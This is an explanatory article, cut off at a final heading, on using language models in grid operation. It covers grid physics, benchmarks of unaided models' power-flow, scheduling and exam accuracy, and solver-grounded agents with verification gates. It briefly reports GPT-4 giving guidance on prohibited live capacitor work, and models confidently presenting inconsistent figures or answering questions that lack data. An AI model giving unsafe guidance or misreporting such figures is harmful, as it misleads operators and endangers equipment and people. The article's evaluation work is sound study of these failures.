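# Deploying language models in power systems: verification, provenance and the credibility of AI-supplied figures

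## Why a power grid needs different rules from a chatbot

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text. Since about 2023 researchers have been connecting language models to grid data and engineering software, and electricity companies are starting to use them to answer questions about the network, run studies and advise control-room staff. Much of the output is prose, but some is figures, such as the voltage at a substation or the loading of a line. A wrong figure can damage equipment or cause a blackout, and it looks the same on the screen as a right one. Most people know language models as chatbots, which answer any question directly, with no fixed task and no required check on the answer. Whether that is good enough for a grid depends largely on how a grid works.

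### Balance, voltage and line limits

Nobody can yet store electricity cheaply in bulk, so generators have to produce it as customers use it. In an alternating-current grid, frequency is the running measure of that balance. It rises when generation exceeds demand and falls when generation is short. The United States holds it at 60 cycles per second and Europe at 50. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), a staff guide from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, describes a series of defences. The momentum of heavy spinning turbines briefly slows any change. Governors on the generators then adjust the steam supply within a fraction of a second, and automatic controls shift output across a whole area. If frequency still falls very low, relays disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the system. Margins can be thin. Kroposki's slide deck *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, from the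 US National Laboratory of the Rockies, puts Texan demand in the cold spell of February 2021 at 69 GW, above the 67 GW "extreme" winter peak.

Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place, depending on the local supply of reactive power. This is the part of alternating-current power that swings back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields and does no net work. If there is too little, voltage sags, motors run poorly and the system can collapse. Too much can raise voltage beyond what the insulation withstands, causing arcs across equipment. Engineers state voltage in per unit (p.u.), a fraction of the nominal value, so 1.05 p.u. is 5% above nominal. A common permitted band is 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. A thermal limit caps the power a line can carry without overheating, and a stability limit caps transfers to maintain voltages and keep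 distant generators synchronized.

Operators cannot steer power down a chosen line as if they were opening a valve. It spreads over every available path, and a change in one place alters flows in others. To find out what will happen, engineers run a power flow, the calculation of voltages and line flows for a given pattern of generation, demand and connections. At every bus (a node where lines, generators or customers meet) the active power entering the network must satisfy

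$$P_i = V_i \sum_{j=1}^{N} V_j \left( G_{ij}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j) + B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j) \right)$$

where $V_i$ and $\theta_i$ are the magnitude and angle of the voltage at bus $i$, $N$ is the number of buses, and $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ come from the electrical properties of the lines. A twin equation governs reactive power. Since each bus appears in its neighbours' equations, no one can solve them one at a time. A solver, meaning conventional software that works from explicit equations, starts with a guess and corrects all the values together until the mismatch almost vanishes. On a standard 14-bus test network this took four rounds in a worked case that Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, present. The same equations also expose a bad answer: anyone who has the network data can put the reported voltages back in and see how far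 they miss.

An N-1 study repeats the calculation with one element missing. Because lines and generators fail without warning, operators must run the system so that the loss of any one of them leaves the rest within emergency limits. After a loss, according to FERC, they must bring the system back within normal limits as soon as practical and in no more than 30 minutes, and into a condition where it could survive the next-worst loss.

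### What a control room sees

The operator monitors the grid from a control room and decides what actions to take, but never observes the network directly. Devices in substations send in readings (telemetry) through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. These readings are incomplete and do not quite agree with one another, so a program called a state estimator combines them with a model of the network to calculate the voltage and angle at every bus. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC, 2017) describes the result as a consistent base case of real-time conditions. Contingency analysis starts from that base case and simulates the loss of one component after another.

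US transmission operators and the reliability coordinators above them must make such an assessment every 30 minutes (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, 2024). The data and the programs can also fail, often enough that FERC and NERC staff have studied how control rooms keep operating when they lose part of either.

Operators also have to handle alarms, which Kroposki says arrive at a rate of 1,000 an hour during a flood, or one every three to four seconds. He asks whether a chatbot could process that much information quickly and still deserve an operator's trust. In his account, operators compare an alarm with similar cases they remember, run a study or simulation, and then issue an instruction, such as telling some generators to raise output and others to lower it. A figure from a language model would enter at the study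 stage, just before the instruction.

### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a text made of tokens $w_1$ to $w_T$, it assigns the probability

$$p(w_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

which means that the model estimates each token from the ones before it and multiplies the estimates together. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters until the texts in a very large collection come out as probable as possible. To answer a question, the program picks a likely next token, appends it, and repeats.

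Kirchhoff's current law requires the current flowing into a node to equal the current flowing out, and a power-flow solver enforces this because the law is one of its equations. A language model's formula does not include the network. It treats "1.03" and "1.07" as two possible continuations of a sentence about a bus voltage, with probabilities that depend on the preceding text and on patterns in the training data. Developers later train the model further on sample answers and on people's preferences between answers. This makes its answers more polite and better formatted, but Rojas and colleagues point out that it does not by itself ensure numerical correctness. A given figure may still be correct, because the model may well have learned the calculation from examples, and measurement can show how often it gets the calculation right. But the way the model produces a figure does not guarantee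 that the figure is correct.

### How the sector first framed the problem

*Exploring the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models*, a commentary in the energy journal *Joule*, was an early assessment of what language models could do for electricity companies. Majumder, Dong and colleagues (2024), researchers at Texas A&M, Harvard and MISO (which runs the transmission grid in much of the central United States), tried OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a range of power-engineering tasks. They found the models useful for searching long documents, writing code and calling other software. The limitations they listed included the scarcity of grid data in training, exposure to cyberattack, a lack of safety guardrails and a poor fit with physical principles.

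One of their trials illustrates the formula above. They gave GPT-4 a small four-bus problem, with the network's electrical properties written out as a matrix, and asked for the voltages. The model miscopied the matrix, tending to substitute one from university lecture notes available online, which the researchers suspected had been in its training data. In another trial, the same request for power-flow code produced programs that called a different solver on each of three occasions. When the researchers added the governing equation and tighter instructions, the code consistently gave the correct solution.

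The commentary also examines safety rules. The models refused when asked outright how to trigger a blackout. But when asked how to do repair work on an energised 400-volt capacitor bank, GPT-4 warned that this was extremely dangerous and still gave general guidelines, although Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's safety manual prohibits such work. A chatbot's guardrails screen for requests that are plainly harmful, so they don't catch a wrong line rating given in answer to a legitimate question.

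Majumder and colleagues described their trials as exploratory, and the models they tested are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence of what a 2026 system can do. Their conclusion that specialised physics-based tools remained indispensable, and that a general language model could assist engineers by calling those tools and summarising the results, has held up better. They did not propose a rule for when a figure may reach an operator. Two years later Rojas and colleagues proposed one, which requires that a trusted tool compute the figure and that the figure pass explicit checks. Their reason was that power systems need a deployment principle distinct from that of open-ended chatbots.

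### The argument for separate rules

If a householder asks a chatbot why the lights dim when the heat pump starts, a muddled answer about starting currents does little harm. The householder can ask again or ask an electrician, and nobody is about to switch anything. But a grid operator with one line out for repair might ask a language model what the voltage at a certain substation will be if the line beside the one under repair trips. If the limit is 1.05 p.u. and the answer is 1.04, the operator can leave things alone. If the answer is 1.06, someone should act now, for instance by having a nearby generator absorb more reactive power. The model could state either number fluently, but general knowledge of electricity isn't enough to tell which is right, because the voltage depends on which circuit breakers are open and how much each generator is producing.

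The operator needs an answer that fits the physical constraints of this particular network, including local facts that a plausible guess will miss. Before the blackout of 28 April 2025, the upper voltage limit on the 400 kV network was 420 kV in Portugal and 435 kV in Spain, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. A reading of 430 kV would have broken the limit in Portugal but not in Spain, where the regulator accepted such values on occasion. The textbook band of 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. gives an upper limit of 420 kV, which was correct for Portugal but would have been a plausible-sounding error for Spain.

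A false figure also tends to affect later decisions. Rojas and colleagues describe hypothetical cases in which a misreported voltage limit ends up in a dispatch decision, which sets how much each generator produces, or a missed violation in a contingency study leaves equipment exposed to damage or the system to a blackout. These cases are credible because control rooms turn figures into instructions, and N-1 operation makes them rely on figures even more. An operator who reads that the system would survive the loss of a line has a reason to do nothing, and no one re-examines that choice until the line fails.

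The Iberian blackout shows how little time operators can have to respond, although none of the causes the panel identified involved AI. At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada. Rising voltage set off one disconnection after another, with another 727 MW lost at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost all its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. Automatic schemes cut off some customers, but this could not stop a failure caused by excess voltage. Spanish operators had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power and lower voltage, and about 58% of that capacity was connected at 12:32. They switched the reactors by hand and could not connect the rest soon enough.

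Faster advice would not solve the problem, because nobody can read a recommendation, check it and act on it in 24 seconds. Checking had to happen earlier, and there was some opportunity that morning, since ENTSO-E dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30. Even then, the decisions involved trade-offs. Operators took agreed measures that damped oscillations on the network but also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the operating range. An adviser that was right about the oscillations but wrong about the effect on voltage would have been worse than none, because operators would have thought both questions settled.

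Short deadlines matter more because a wrong figure can look just like a right one. In April 2026, Rojas and colleagues gave GPT-4o, then about two years old, a textbook exercise that required it to combine three electrical loads and report four totals. It got three right, including an active power of 900 W and an apparent power of 913.2 VA. It gave the reactive power as 100 var, but since $S^2 = P^2 + Q^2$, its own figures imply about 154.7 var. The wrong total appeared in the same list and format as the right ones, complete with a unit, so a reader could find the error only by redoing the calculation. That takes a minute with a calculator here, but for a network with thousands of buses it means running the solver, which the operator could have done in the first place.

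Finally, the organisations that run a power grid are legally accountable for how they run it. Legislation passed in 2005 made reliability standards mandatory in the United States. NERC develops and enforces them, FERC approves them, and they bind the users, owners and operators of the high-voltage system. FERC lists the principal organisations that run the grid as reliability coordinators, balancing authorities, transmission operators, generator operators and distribution providers. The list includes neither language models nor the companies that sell them. The law requires companies to run the system in a prescribed manner, though FERC notes that Congress did not outlaw blackouts themselves. A company will find it hard to show that it met this duty if it acted on a number whose origin nobody can trace.

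### Where the argument stops

Time pressure, serious consequences of error and legal duty apply to every program in a control room, not only to language models. Operators have used fallible software for decades, and solvers also go wrong when someone feeds them stale data or the wrong network. The case for treating a language model differently rests on two facts together: it produces figures without enforcing the circuit laws, and the finished text gives no sign when a figure breaks them. Most of this objection disappears if the system computes the figure outside the model and checks it before showing it, even if the operator sees what looks like a chat window. Knowing that a product "has tools" does not help much. GPT-4 wrote and ran code in the 2024 trials, but it could still choose an unsuitable method, and nothing required it to test the result.

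The word "grid" is also too broad, because much of the work electricity companies do has no bearing on voltages. Kroposki lists documents for rate cases (the proceedings in which regulators set prices), policy drafting, support for call centres and billing disputes alongside power-flow optimisation and fault detection. Chen and Anderson (2025), in *Connecting Minds*, describe twenty uses that they consider realistic for utilities, five each in operations, asset management, planning and analytics, and energy management and protection. Such groupings follow a utility's departments and are a poor guide to how much harm a wrong answer would do. Someone who uses a language model to tidy a letter to customers needs about the same safeguards as an insurer would, and doesn't need a power-flow solver. Rojas and colleagues themselves let the language model read requests, retrieve documents and draft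 summaries, and forbid it only to compute physical quantities.

The stricter rules should therefore apply wherever a wrong figure could have serious consequences, whatever the industry or department. Even document search, which Majumder and colleagues counted among the promising applications, can need them. A sample grid code used by Rojas and colleagues tells the operator to curtail local generation once voltage has exceeded 1.05 p.u. for more than 60 seconds. A trainee revising for an exam and an operator whose screen has shown 1.062 p.u. for 90 seconds could both ask the same search tool for that limit. If the tool returns the limit from a superseded edition, the trainee loses a mark, but the operator may fail to correct an overvoltage.

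Planning studies look ahead by anything from a day to many years, so engineers usually have time to repeat a calculation. Errors still matter because a company may order equipment or postpone a new line based on the result. A planning figure therefore needs the same proof of correctness as an operating one, but the checks can be slower and can include review by a second engineer.

Sorting requests by consequence can fail in practice because the person asking doesn't always know what the consequence will be. An engineer might request a rough line loading for a slide, a colleague might copy it into a handover note, and by evening an operator might be reading it with no indication that it was rough. A cautious company would therefore assume that somebody may act on any figure about the present or planned state of its network, and let the author of a letter or a lesson claim an exception.

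## What language models get wrong when they answer power-system questions unaided

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups gave language models power-system problems to answer unaided, meaning without a solver or running code. The models did well on quantities that hardly vary or that the question already contains. They did much worse on quantities that depend on the whole network at once, which are usually the ones an operator needs.

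### Four totals for three loads

The smallest example is the textbook exercise that Rojas and colleagues gave to GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. It has three loads connected in parallel: 200 W at unity power factor, 400 W at 0.8 lagging and 300 W at 0.9 leading. Power factor is active power divided by apparent power. A lagging load, such as a motor, absorbs reactive power, and a leading load, such as a capacitor, supplies it. For a load with active power $P$ and power factor $\mathrm{pf}$, the size of the reactive power is

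$$Q = P\tan(\arccos \mathrm{pf})$$

The first load has no reactive power. The second absorbs 400 × 0.75 = 300 var and the third supplies 300 × 0.484 = 145.3 var, so the net reactive power absorbed is 154.7 var. With 900 W of active power, the apparent power is 913.2 VA and the overall power factor is 0.9855.

GPT-4o gave the total reactive power as 100 var but got the other three answers right. A total of 100 var would give an apparent power of 905.5 VA and a power factor of 0.994, so the apparent power in the answer cannot have been calculated from the reactive power printed beside it. A student working on paper would be unlikely to make this mistake, because they would usually calculate the apparent power from the reactive power, whereas nothing forces the four numbers in generated text to agree.

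This was a single answer from an old model. When Rojas and colleagues placed two solved examples before the same question, the model returned 154.7 var. The exercise shows one way an answer can go wrong, but not how often this happens.

### Power flow from the prompt alone

Rojas and colleagues also ran a larger test on power flow itself. They used four standard networks, the IEEE test systems with 14, 30, 57 and 118 buses. Because solutions to these are widely published and a model might remember them, the researchers made 40 variants of each network by randomly changing the loads and generator settings. They put the data for each case into the prompt and asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, all from the first half of 2026, for the complete solution. The reference answers came from pandapower, an open-source solver.

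The table gives the average errors. In each cell the order is Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5.

| Network | Voltage error (p.u.) | Line-flow error (MW) | Power-balance residual (MW per bus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 0.007 / 0.002 / 0.002 | 5.2 / 2.3 / 3.1 | 8.6 / 1.2 / 2.2 |
| 30 buses | 0.009 / 0.007 / 0.006 | 10.9 / 7.3 / 6.4 | 12.2 / 9.1 / 8.6 |
| 57 buses | 0.099 / 0.100 / 0.087 | 31.1 / 31.8 / 40.6 | 38.6 / 33.7 / 44.4 |
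| 118 buses | 0.007 / 0.008 / 0.007 | 67.8 / 53.7 / 98.8 | 95.2 / 60.7 / 83.1 |

A residual is the amount by which a result misses an equation it ought to satisfy. Here the equation is the balance of active power at a bus:

$$\Delta P_i = P_i^{\mathrm{inj}} - \sum_{j} P_{ij}$$

where $P_i^{\mathrm{inj}}$ is the net power that generators and loads put into bus $i$, and $P_{ij}$ is the flow the model reported from bus $i$ towards bus $j$. A correct solution leaves nothing over. The test does not need the right answer for comparison, since it only asks whether the model's own flows add up. On the 118-bus network they missed by 61 to 95 MW at the average bus. Summed over the whole network, that is more than 7,000 MW of discrepancy even for GPT-5.4, which did best.

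The errors are smaller on the 14-bus network. Its largest flow in the standard case is 157 MW, so an average error of 2 to 5 MW might be acceptable for a rough estimate, but not for a line running close to its thermal limit. The average also doesn't show how large the error is on the worst line. Errors grow quickly with network size, and real transmission grids have far more than 118 buses.

### Why the voltages look right when the flows are wrong

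On a 118-bus system, the answers that had line-flow errors of 54 to 99 MW had voltage errors of less than 1%. This looks contradictory because the same set of equations determines both flows and voltages.

Voltages are easy to guess because grid companies work to hold every bus near its nominal value. If the true voltages all lie between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u., a guess of 1.0 at every bus is off by at most 0.05. Case data also normally include the voltage that each generator is set to hold, so a model can copy some of the answers from the question.

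Flows have no typical value to fall back on. The active power on a line depends mostly on the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends. If resistance is small, then approximately

$$P_{ij} \approx \frac{V_i V_j}{X_{ij}} \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Take a reactance of 0.06 p.u. on a base of 100 MVA, with both voltages at 1.0. One degree of angle difference then carries about 29 MW. A model can get every voltage magnitude exactly right, be one degree out on an angle, and misstate the flow by 29 MW.

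In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) found the same split in a harder task, optimal power flow, which means finding the cheapest generator outputs that respect the physics and the operating limits. The researchers tested smaller open models from 2024 and 2025, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On the 14-bus network, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 kept 98.7% of voltages and all the generators within limits, but power balanced at only 7.5% of the buses.

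Almost every model in that study met 55 to 60% of the constraints, regardless of its size. Balance checks made up about 40% of the constraints, so a model that failed all of them and passed everything else would still score about 60%. The researchers also trained the Qwen3 model further, rewarding it for each constraint it met. Its voltage score rose to 99.6% while its balance score fell to 6.25%, so the extra training seems to have taught it more about what a plausible answer looks like.

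The 57-bus results of Rojas and colleagues do not fit this explanation. All three models' voltages were off by 0.087 to 0.100 p.u., at least ten times their error on any other network. If the true voltages lay within the usual band, guessing 1.0 p.u. at every bus would have been more accurate than any of the models. Rojas and colleagues attribute the error to unaided models being unreliable on larger systems, but the voltage error is small again on 118 buses. Three models from two companies were off by nearly the same amount, which suggests something peculiar about the 57-bus cases, perhaps random variants with voltages far from nominal. Someone should repeat that part of the test before anyone relies on it.

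### Charging schedules that look cheap

A power flow has a definite answer to compare against. A schedule is a different kind of problem, because many schedules are possible and some are better than others. Rojas and colleagues used records from a workplace charging site for electric vehicles at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The site could draw at most 50 kW. For each of 20 days, a planner had to divide the day into 96 quarter-hours and decide how much power each car received in each one, given its arrival, its departure, the energy its driver had requested and the fastest rate it could accept. The task was to minimise

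$$\sum_{i}\Big(\lambda\,u_i + \sum_{t} p_{i,t}\,c_t\,\Delta t\Big)$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is the power going to car $i$ in quarter-hour $t$, $\Delta t$ is a quarter of an hour, $c_t$ is the electricity price and $u_i$ is the energy car $i$ still lacks when it leaves. The researchers set the penalty $\lambda$ at a million dollars per kilowatt-hour, so that no saving on electricity could outweigh the penalty for leaving a car short of energy. A conventional solver found the best possible schedule. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to write out the whole schedule from a written description of the problem. The table gives averages over five runs.

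| Schedule from | Cost | Peak load | Energy not delivered | Cars fully served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver (optimum) | $100.83 | 47.4 kW | 27.8 kWh | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | $95.29 | 76.9 kW | 209.5 kWh | 36.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | $62.84 | 28.1 kW | 264.6 kWh | 27.9% |

Even the optimum leaves some cars short of charge, because 50 kW is not enough for everyone on busy days. The models left 7.5 and 9.5 times as much energy undelivered. On cost alone, both look better than the optimum, but Sonnet 4.6's bill was 38% lower because it delivered less energy to the cars.

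The two models erred in opposite directions on peak power. GPT-4o's average peak was more than 50% above the site limit, yet it still delivered too little energy. Rojas and colleagues write that both models broke the 50 kW limit, but Sonnet 4.6's average peak was only 28 kW, so on its typical day drivers went without charge while nearly half the site's capacity went unused. A program that checked only the hard limits could pass such a schedule, since using too little power doesn't break them.

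### Whether a better prompt helps

When a model fails, the easiest remedy is to change the request. Adding two solved examples corrected the reactive power in the three-load exercise, and Majumder and colleagues got better code in 2024 by supplying the governing equation. Chen, Huang and Sun (2026) tested the idea more systematically in *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation*. They used a three-bus network, with a generator at one bus and loads at the other two, and asked for the generator's active or reactive output.

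The models had to use the Gauss–Seidel method, which appears in most power-engineering textbooks. It starts from a guess and recalculates the voltage at each load bus from the latest voltages at its neighbours:

$$V_i^{\mathrm{new}} = \frac{1}{Y_{ii}}\left[\frac{P_i - jQ_i}{V_i^{*}} - \sum_{k \neq i} Y_{ik} V_k\right]$$

The voltages are complex numbers with a magnitude and an angle, the star marks the complex conjugate, $j$ is the imaginary unit, and the $Y$ terms come from the properties of the lines. The calculation cycles through the buses until the values change by less than 0.0001.

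In January 2026 the researchers tested three models on 50 random cases, each worded in four ways. One version was a plain paragraph, and another added a solved example. The other two gave a step-by-step procedure, either as text or alongside data in JSON, a machine-readable format, and required the model to write out every round of the calculation. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025 preview), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and, as a weak baseline, GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023).

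Gemini came within 5% of the right answer in 54% of cases with the plain paragraph, 40% with a solved example added, 16% with the written procedure and 22% with the JSON version. Claude stayed at 38% whatever the wording, and GPT-3.5 never got above 2%. The researchers consider an error below 1% good enough for a solver, and Gemini achieved that in only 10% of cases with its best wording.

The study's follow-up undermines the conclusion that simple prompts work best. On 100 new cases with closely related wordings, the ranking of the models held up, but the best result, 53% of answers within 5%, came from Gemini writing out its iterations, which had been its worst approach the first time. Each case also got only one answer, at a setting that lets answers vary from run to run. Structured prompts evidently change the results, but nobody could predict whether they would help or hurt.

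The percentages in this study are safer to use than its average errors. It lists errors such as 0.257 "MW/MVar", which cannot be right because most answers missed by more than 1%, and 1% of the generator's active output is several megawatts. The errors are probably in per unit on the 100 MVA base, which would make 0.257 about 26 MW.

Reactive power was again the weak point. With the written procedure, all 21 of Claude's answers on reactive power were wrong by more than 20%, so its 19 answers within 5% all came from the 29 questions about active power, a success rate of about two-thirds. Chen and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that textbooks ask for active power more often and so models have been trained on fewer reactive-power problems. The overall score of 38% hides this difference, and the reactive-power result matters more to anyone managing voltage.

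### Multiple choice and open questions

Many of the questions utility staff ask don't involve calculation. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a utility-funded research organisation, had 94 specialists write and review questions in 35 areas of power engineering. In EPRI's *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025), the leading models scored 83 to 86% when the questions were multiple-choice. Accuracy dropped by about 27 percentage points when the models had to write their own answers. On expert-level questions, the top models scored between 46 and 71%.

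The slides from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) list scores for four models, all from 2025. EPRI ran each model three times, took the median, and weighted the hardest questions three times as heavily as the easiest. The models could search the web in both rounds compared here.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
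| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 88% | 67% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 88% | 64% | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 88% | 63% | 25 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 88% | 52% | 36 |

A utility comparing the four models on their multiple-choice scores would see them as equal, but on open questions the best scores 15 points higher than the worst. A list of options helps because a model can recognise the right answer or rule out the others. Questions asked in a control room don't come with such a list. The models had web access, which had added at most four points on the multiple-choice questions, so a lack of reference material doesn't explain the drop in scores on open questions.

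The open-ended round used a reworded subset of the multiple-choice questions (EPRI, 2026), so part of the drop may come from which questions EPRI selected. Written answers are also harder to mark than multiple-choice ones, which makes the size of the drop less certain. The benchmark mainly measures engineering knowledge, and a model could do well on it and still be unable to produce a power flow.

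### Whether newer models will close the gap

Several of these models were already old when the researchers published their results, so the results may no longer hold in late 2026. The best evidence on this comes from *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026). *PS-HalluBench* tested ten models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, without tools on 200 questions written by hand. There were 40 questions each on numerical problems, network connections, violations of operating limits, false premises and missing information. A numerical operating value had to be within 2% of the reference.

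GPT-5.1, from November 2025, got 61% right overall, and GPT-5.4, released months later, got 73.5%. The largest gain was on questions about violations of operating limits, which are the closest to what an operator asks. GPT-5.1 answered 13 of those 40 questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 25. With 40 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, but chance is unlikely to explain a 30-point rise. Improvement this fast is a good reason not to treat any of these scores as the best that language models can do.

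GPT-5.4 got 15 of the 40 questions wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose, so this error rate doesn't apply to routine work. GPT-5.4 took a median of 193 seconds to answer the questions on limits, which involved small networks that a solver handles in well under a second.

Models also tended to answer when they should have declined. In one question, a lossless line has voltages of 1.00 and 1.01 p.u. at its ends, and the model must determine which way the active power flows. The direction depends on the voltage angles, which are not given. Together, the ten models handled 78% of the answerable questions in this group correctly, but only 41% of the unanswerable ones. GPT-5.4 did far better than most, with 87.5% across the whole group. The prompts did not tell the models they could report missing information, and an explicit instruction to do so might have helped.

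However, a newer model can be less accurate at some calculations. In the power-flow test of Rojas and colleagues, GPT-5.5 gave more accurate voltages than GPT-5.4 on all four networks but less accurate line flows on three of them. On the 118-bus network, its average line-flow error was 99 MW, compared with 54 MW for GPT-5.4. EPRI, which adds new models to a live version of its benchmark, still reports in *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* that models do better on multiple-choice questions than on short answers. A search found no tests of GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4 on unaided power-system calculations, so it is unclear how much the latest models have improved.

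### What a higher score could settle

If a later model matched the solver on every test described here, that would refute any claim that language models are incapable of the calculation, and arguments for separate rules could no longer rely on that claim. Unaided answers would also be reasonable for teaching, rough sizing and other work where an occasional mistake does little harm.

The test would need to be stricter for operating decisions. It would have to use networks of realistic size that the model had never seen, and report the worst errors and the share of missed violations as well as the averages. Researchers already examine conventional software this way. *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses* (2026) reports each solver's mean and worst-case violation of the balance equations, and how often it converges on a solution.

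An accuracy score measures past answers and doesn't show whether the next one is right. If operators simulate the loss of each of 1,000 grid elements every 30 minutes, they get 48,000 results a day. A model that was right 99.9% of the time would get 48 of them wrong. If one of the 48 hides an overload, the operator can't identify it from the accuracy rate. Solvers also fail, but a solver that can't find a solution normally reports that it did not converge. When the unaided models in these tests returned flows that missed the power balance by thousands of megawatts, they presented them in the same form as any other answer.

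Benchmark prompts also include a complete and correct description of the network. In a control room, the prompt may still show a line in service that went out for repair an hour ago. Even a perfectly accurate model would then give an answer that doesn't apply to the current network. A solver with the same outdated data would do the same, but an engineer could find the mistake by opening its input file, which would show the line as connected.

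## Letting a solver compute and the language model explain

Calculations that an unaided language model fails at are routine for a solver. The natural remedy is to leave them to the solver and use the language model for the parts of the job that involve language. Rojas and colleagues state this as a rule that every numerical result a system reports must come from a trusted tool and pass explicit verification. They call a system that follows the rule solver-grounded.

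### Three roles

Under the rule, the language model interprets the request, plans the work, chooses the tools and explains the results, while the trusted tool does the computing. A verification gate then tests both the result and the text that reports it, and shows the operator the figure only if both pass. If either fails, the system must report that it has no valid result, and why. Rojas and colleagues call this safe failure.

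A trusted tool is any solver, simulator or other numerical model with explicit assumptions and outputs that can be checked. It doesn't have to be infallible. Engineers already check that a power flow converged and had the right inputs before they rely on it. The rule keeps that practice but changes who sets up the case, runs the solver and reads its messages.

The slow part of a study is the work around the solver. Rojas and colleagues say experts spend most of their time preparing data, setting up cases, repeating runs and writing reports. They give no measurements, but the claim is plausible, and it explains why they want a language model to help with that work rather than replace the solver.

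### One request from start to finish

Rojas and colleagues trace how PFAgent, their power-flow agent, handles an engineer's request to run a power flow on the standard 14-bus network and list any voltage violations. An agent is a program in which a language model picks a tool and uses the result to choose the next step, repeating this until it has an answer.

The model first parses the request, written $x$, into things to do: load a network, solve it and compare the voltages with limits. Together with the current state of the network and any earlier results, this makes up the task state $h_i$, where $i$ counts the steps. The model then chooses the case by calling a function that loads the 14-bus data, and calls the solver. Each call has the form

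$$z_i = \mathcal{T}_{k_i}(h_i)$$

where $k_i$ identifies the tool, $\mathcal{T}_{k_i}$ is the tool itself and $z_i$ is its output. The solver here is pandapower, which also supplied the reference answers for the tests of unaided models.

The agent has to check the solver's status before using any voltages. Here the calculation converged in four iterations. If it had not converged, there would have been no valid voltages to report, and the agent should have failed safely. Another call compares each voltage with the band from 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. and returns three buses above it, at 1.070, 1.062 and 1.090 p.u.

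Only now does the model draft its answer:

$$y = \mathcal{H}_\theta(x, c, z)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_\theta$ is the language model with parameters $\theta$, $c$ is any other context, such as retrieved documents, and $z$ is the collection of tool outputs. The model still predicts one token at a time, but "1.070" is now in its input, so it has to copy the number instead of calculating it. Copying is much easier, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the model will copy correctly. The gate therefore receives $x$, $c$, $z$ and $y$ and, among other checks, compares the figures in the answer with those the tool returned.

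The published example also contains an error that such a comparison could miss. PFAgent reports the three high voltages at buses 5, 6 and 7. In the usual numbering of this network they are at buses 6, 7 and 8, so the agent has probably passed on pandapower's internal index, which starts from zero. An engineer working from a printed diagram would check the wrong buses. Bus 1, which is set to 1.060 p.u. in the standard data, is also above the limit but missing from the list, so the printed example may be abridged.

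### The charging agent

Rojas and colleagues also returned to the 20 days of workplace charging on which the unaided models had left most cars short of energy. This time they gave the model access to an optimiser through CVXPY, a Python package for stating and solving optimisation problems. The agent works in three stages:

1. The model reads a description of the day and extracts each car's arrival, departure, energy request and maximum charging rate. "Arrives 6pm" becomes quarter-hour 72, counting from midnight. If something is missing, the agent asks the user for it.
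2. The optimiser computes the schedule and returns it with a summary of the cost, the peak load, the energy not delivered and the share of cars fully served.
3. The model explains the summary in ordinary language, using only the figures in it.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scheduled the 20 days five times, at a setting that lets their output vary between runs. Both matched the optimiser on every measure, including the average cost of $100.83. No run contained a failed or misread tool call. The agent took about 30 seconds to schedule a day, while a direct call to the optimiser took less than one second.

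The results should agree to the cent, because the task is a linear program, a type of problem for which a solver can find the best possible answer no matter who supplies the data. Rojas and colleagues make the same point, arguing that the test measures how often the language model spoils an otherwise correct result. Misreading one departure time would usually change the cost or the undelivered energy, so a hundred clean runs per model are good evidence that both models, including the older one, GPT-4o, could parse this kind of request.

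The test is weaker evidence about the explanation, which the results do not score separately. A shared checker recomputed the measures from the agent's schedule, so an error in the explanation would not have affected them.

The extra 29 seconds aren't worthwhile if a site draws up the same schedule every night from a database. There is nothing to interpret, and calling the optimiser directly is faster and removes a source of error. The agent is more useful for questions that nobody has built a form for, because users can ask in plain words what happens if a charger fails, the site limit drops or another car arrives.

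### The power-flow agent

Rojas and colleagues tested PFAgent on the same 160 cases and three models as in their test of unaided power flow. Average line-flow errors ranged from 2 to 99 MW without the solver and were about 0.0025 MW or less with it. Voltage errors with the solver averaged no more than 0.00004 p.u. Rounding flows to two decimal places alone causes an average error of 0.0025 MW, so it probably accounts for most of the remaining line-flow error.

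Rojas and colleagues use a third measure, the power-balance residual, to test faithfulness, meaning agreement between the written figures and the tool's. They report a residual of less than a millionth of a megawatt for the agent, but they calculated it from pandapower's full-precision solution rather than the agent's answer, so it shows only that pandapower had solved its own equations. When they recalculated it from the agent's rounded output, the residual was about 0.001 MW, which is still negligible and is better evidence about the agent.

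### How much a run without failures can prove

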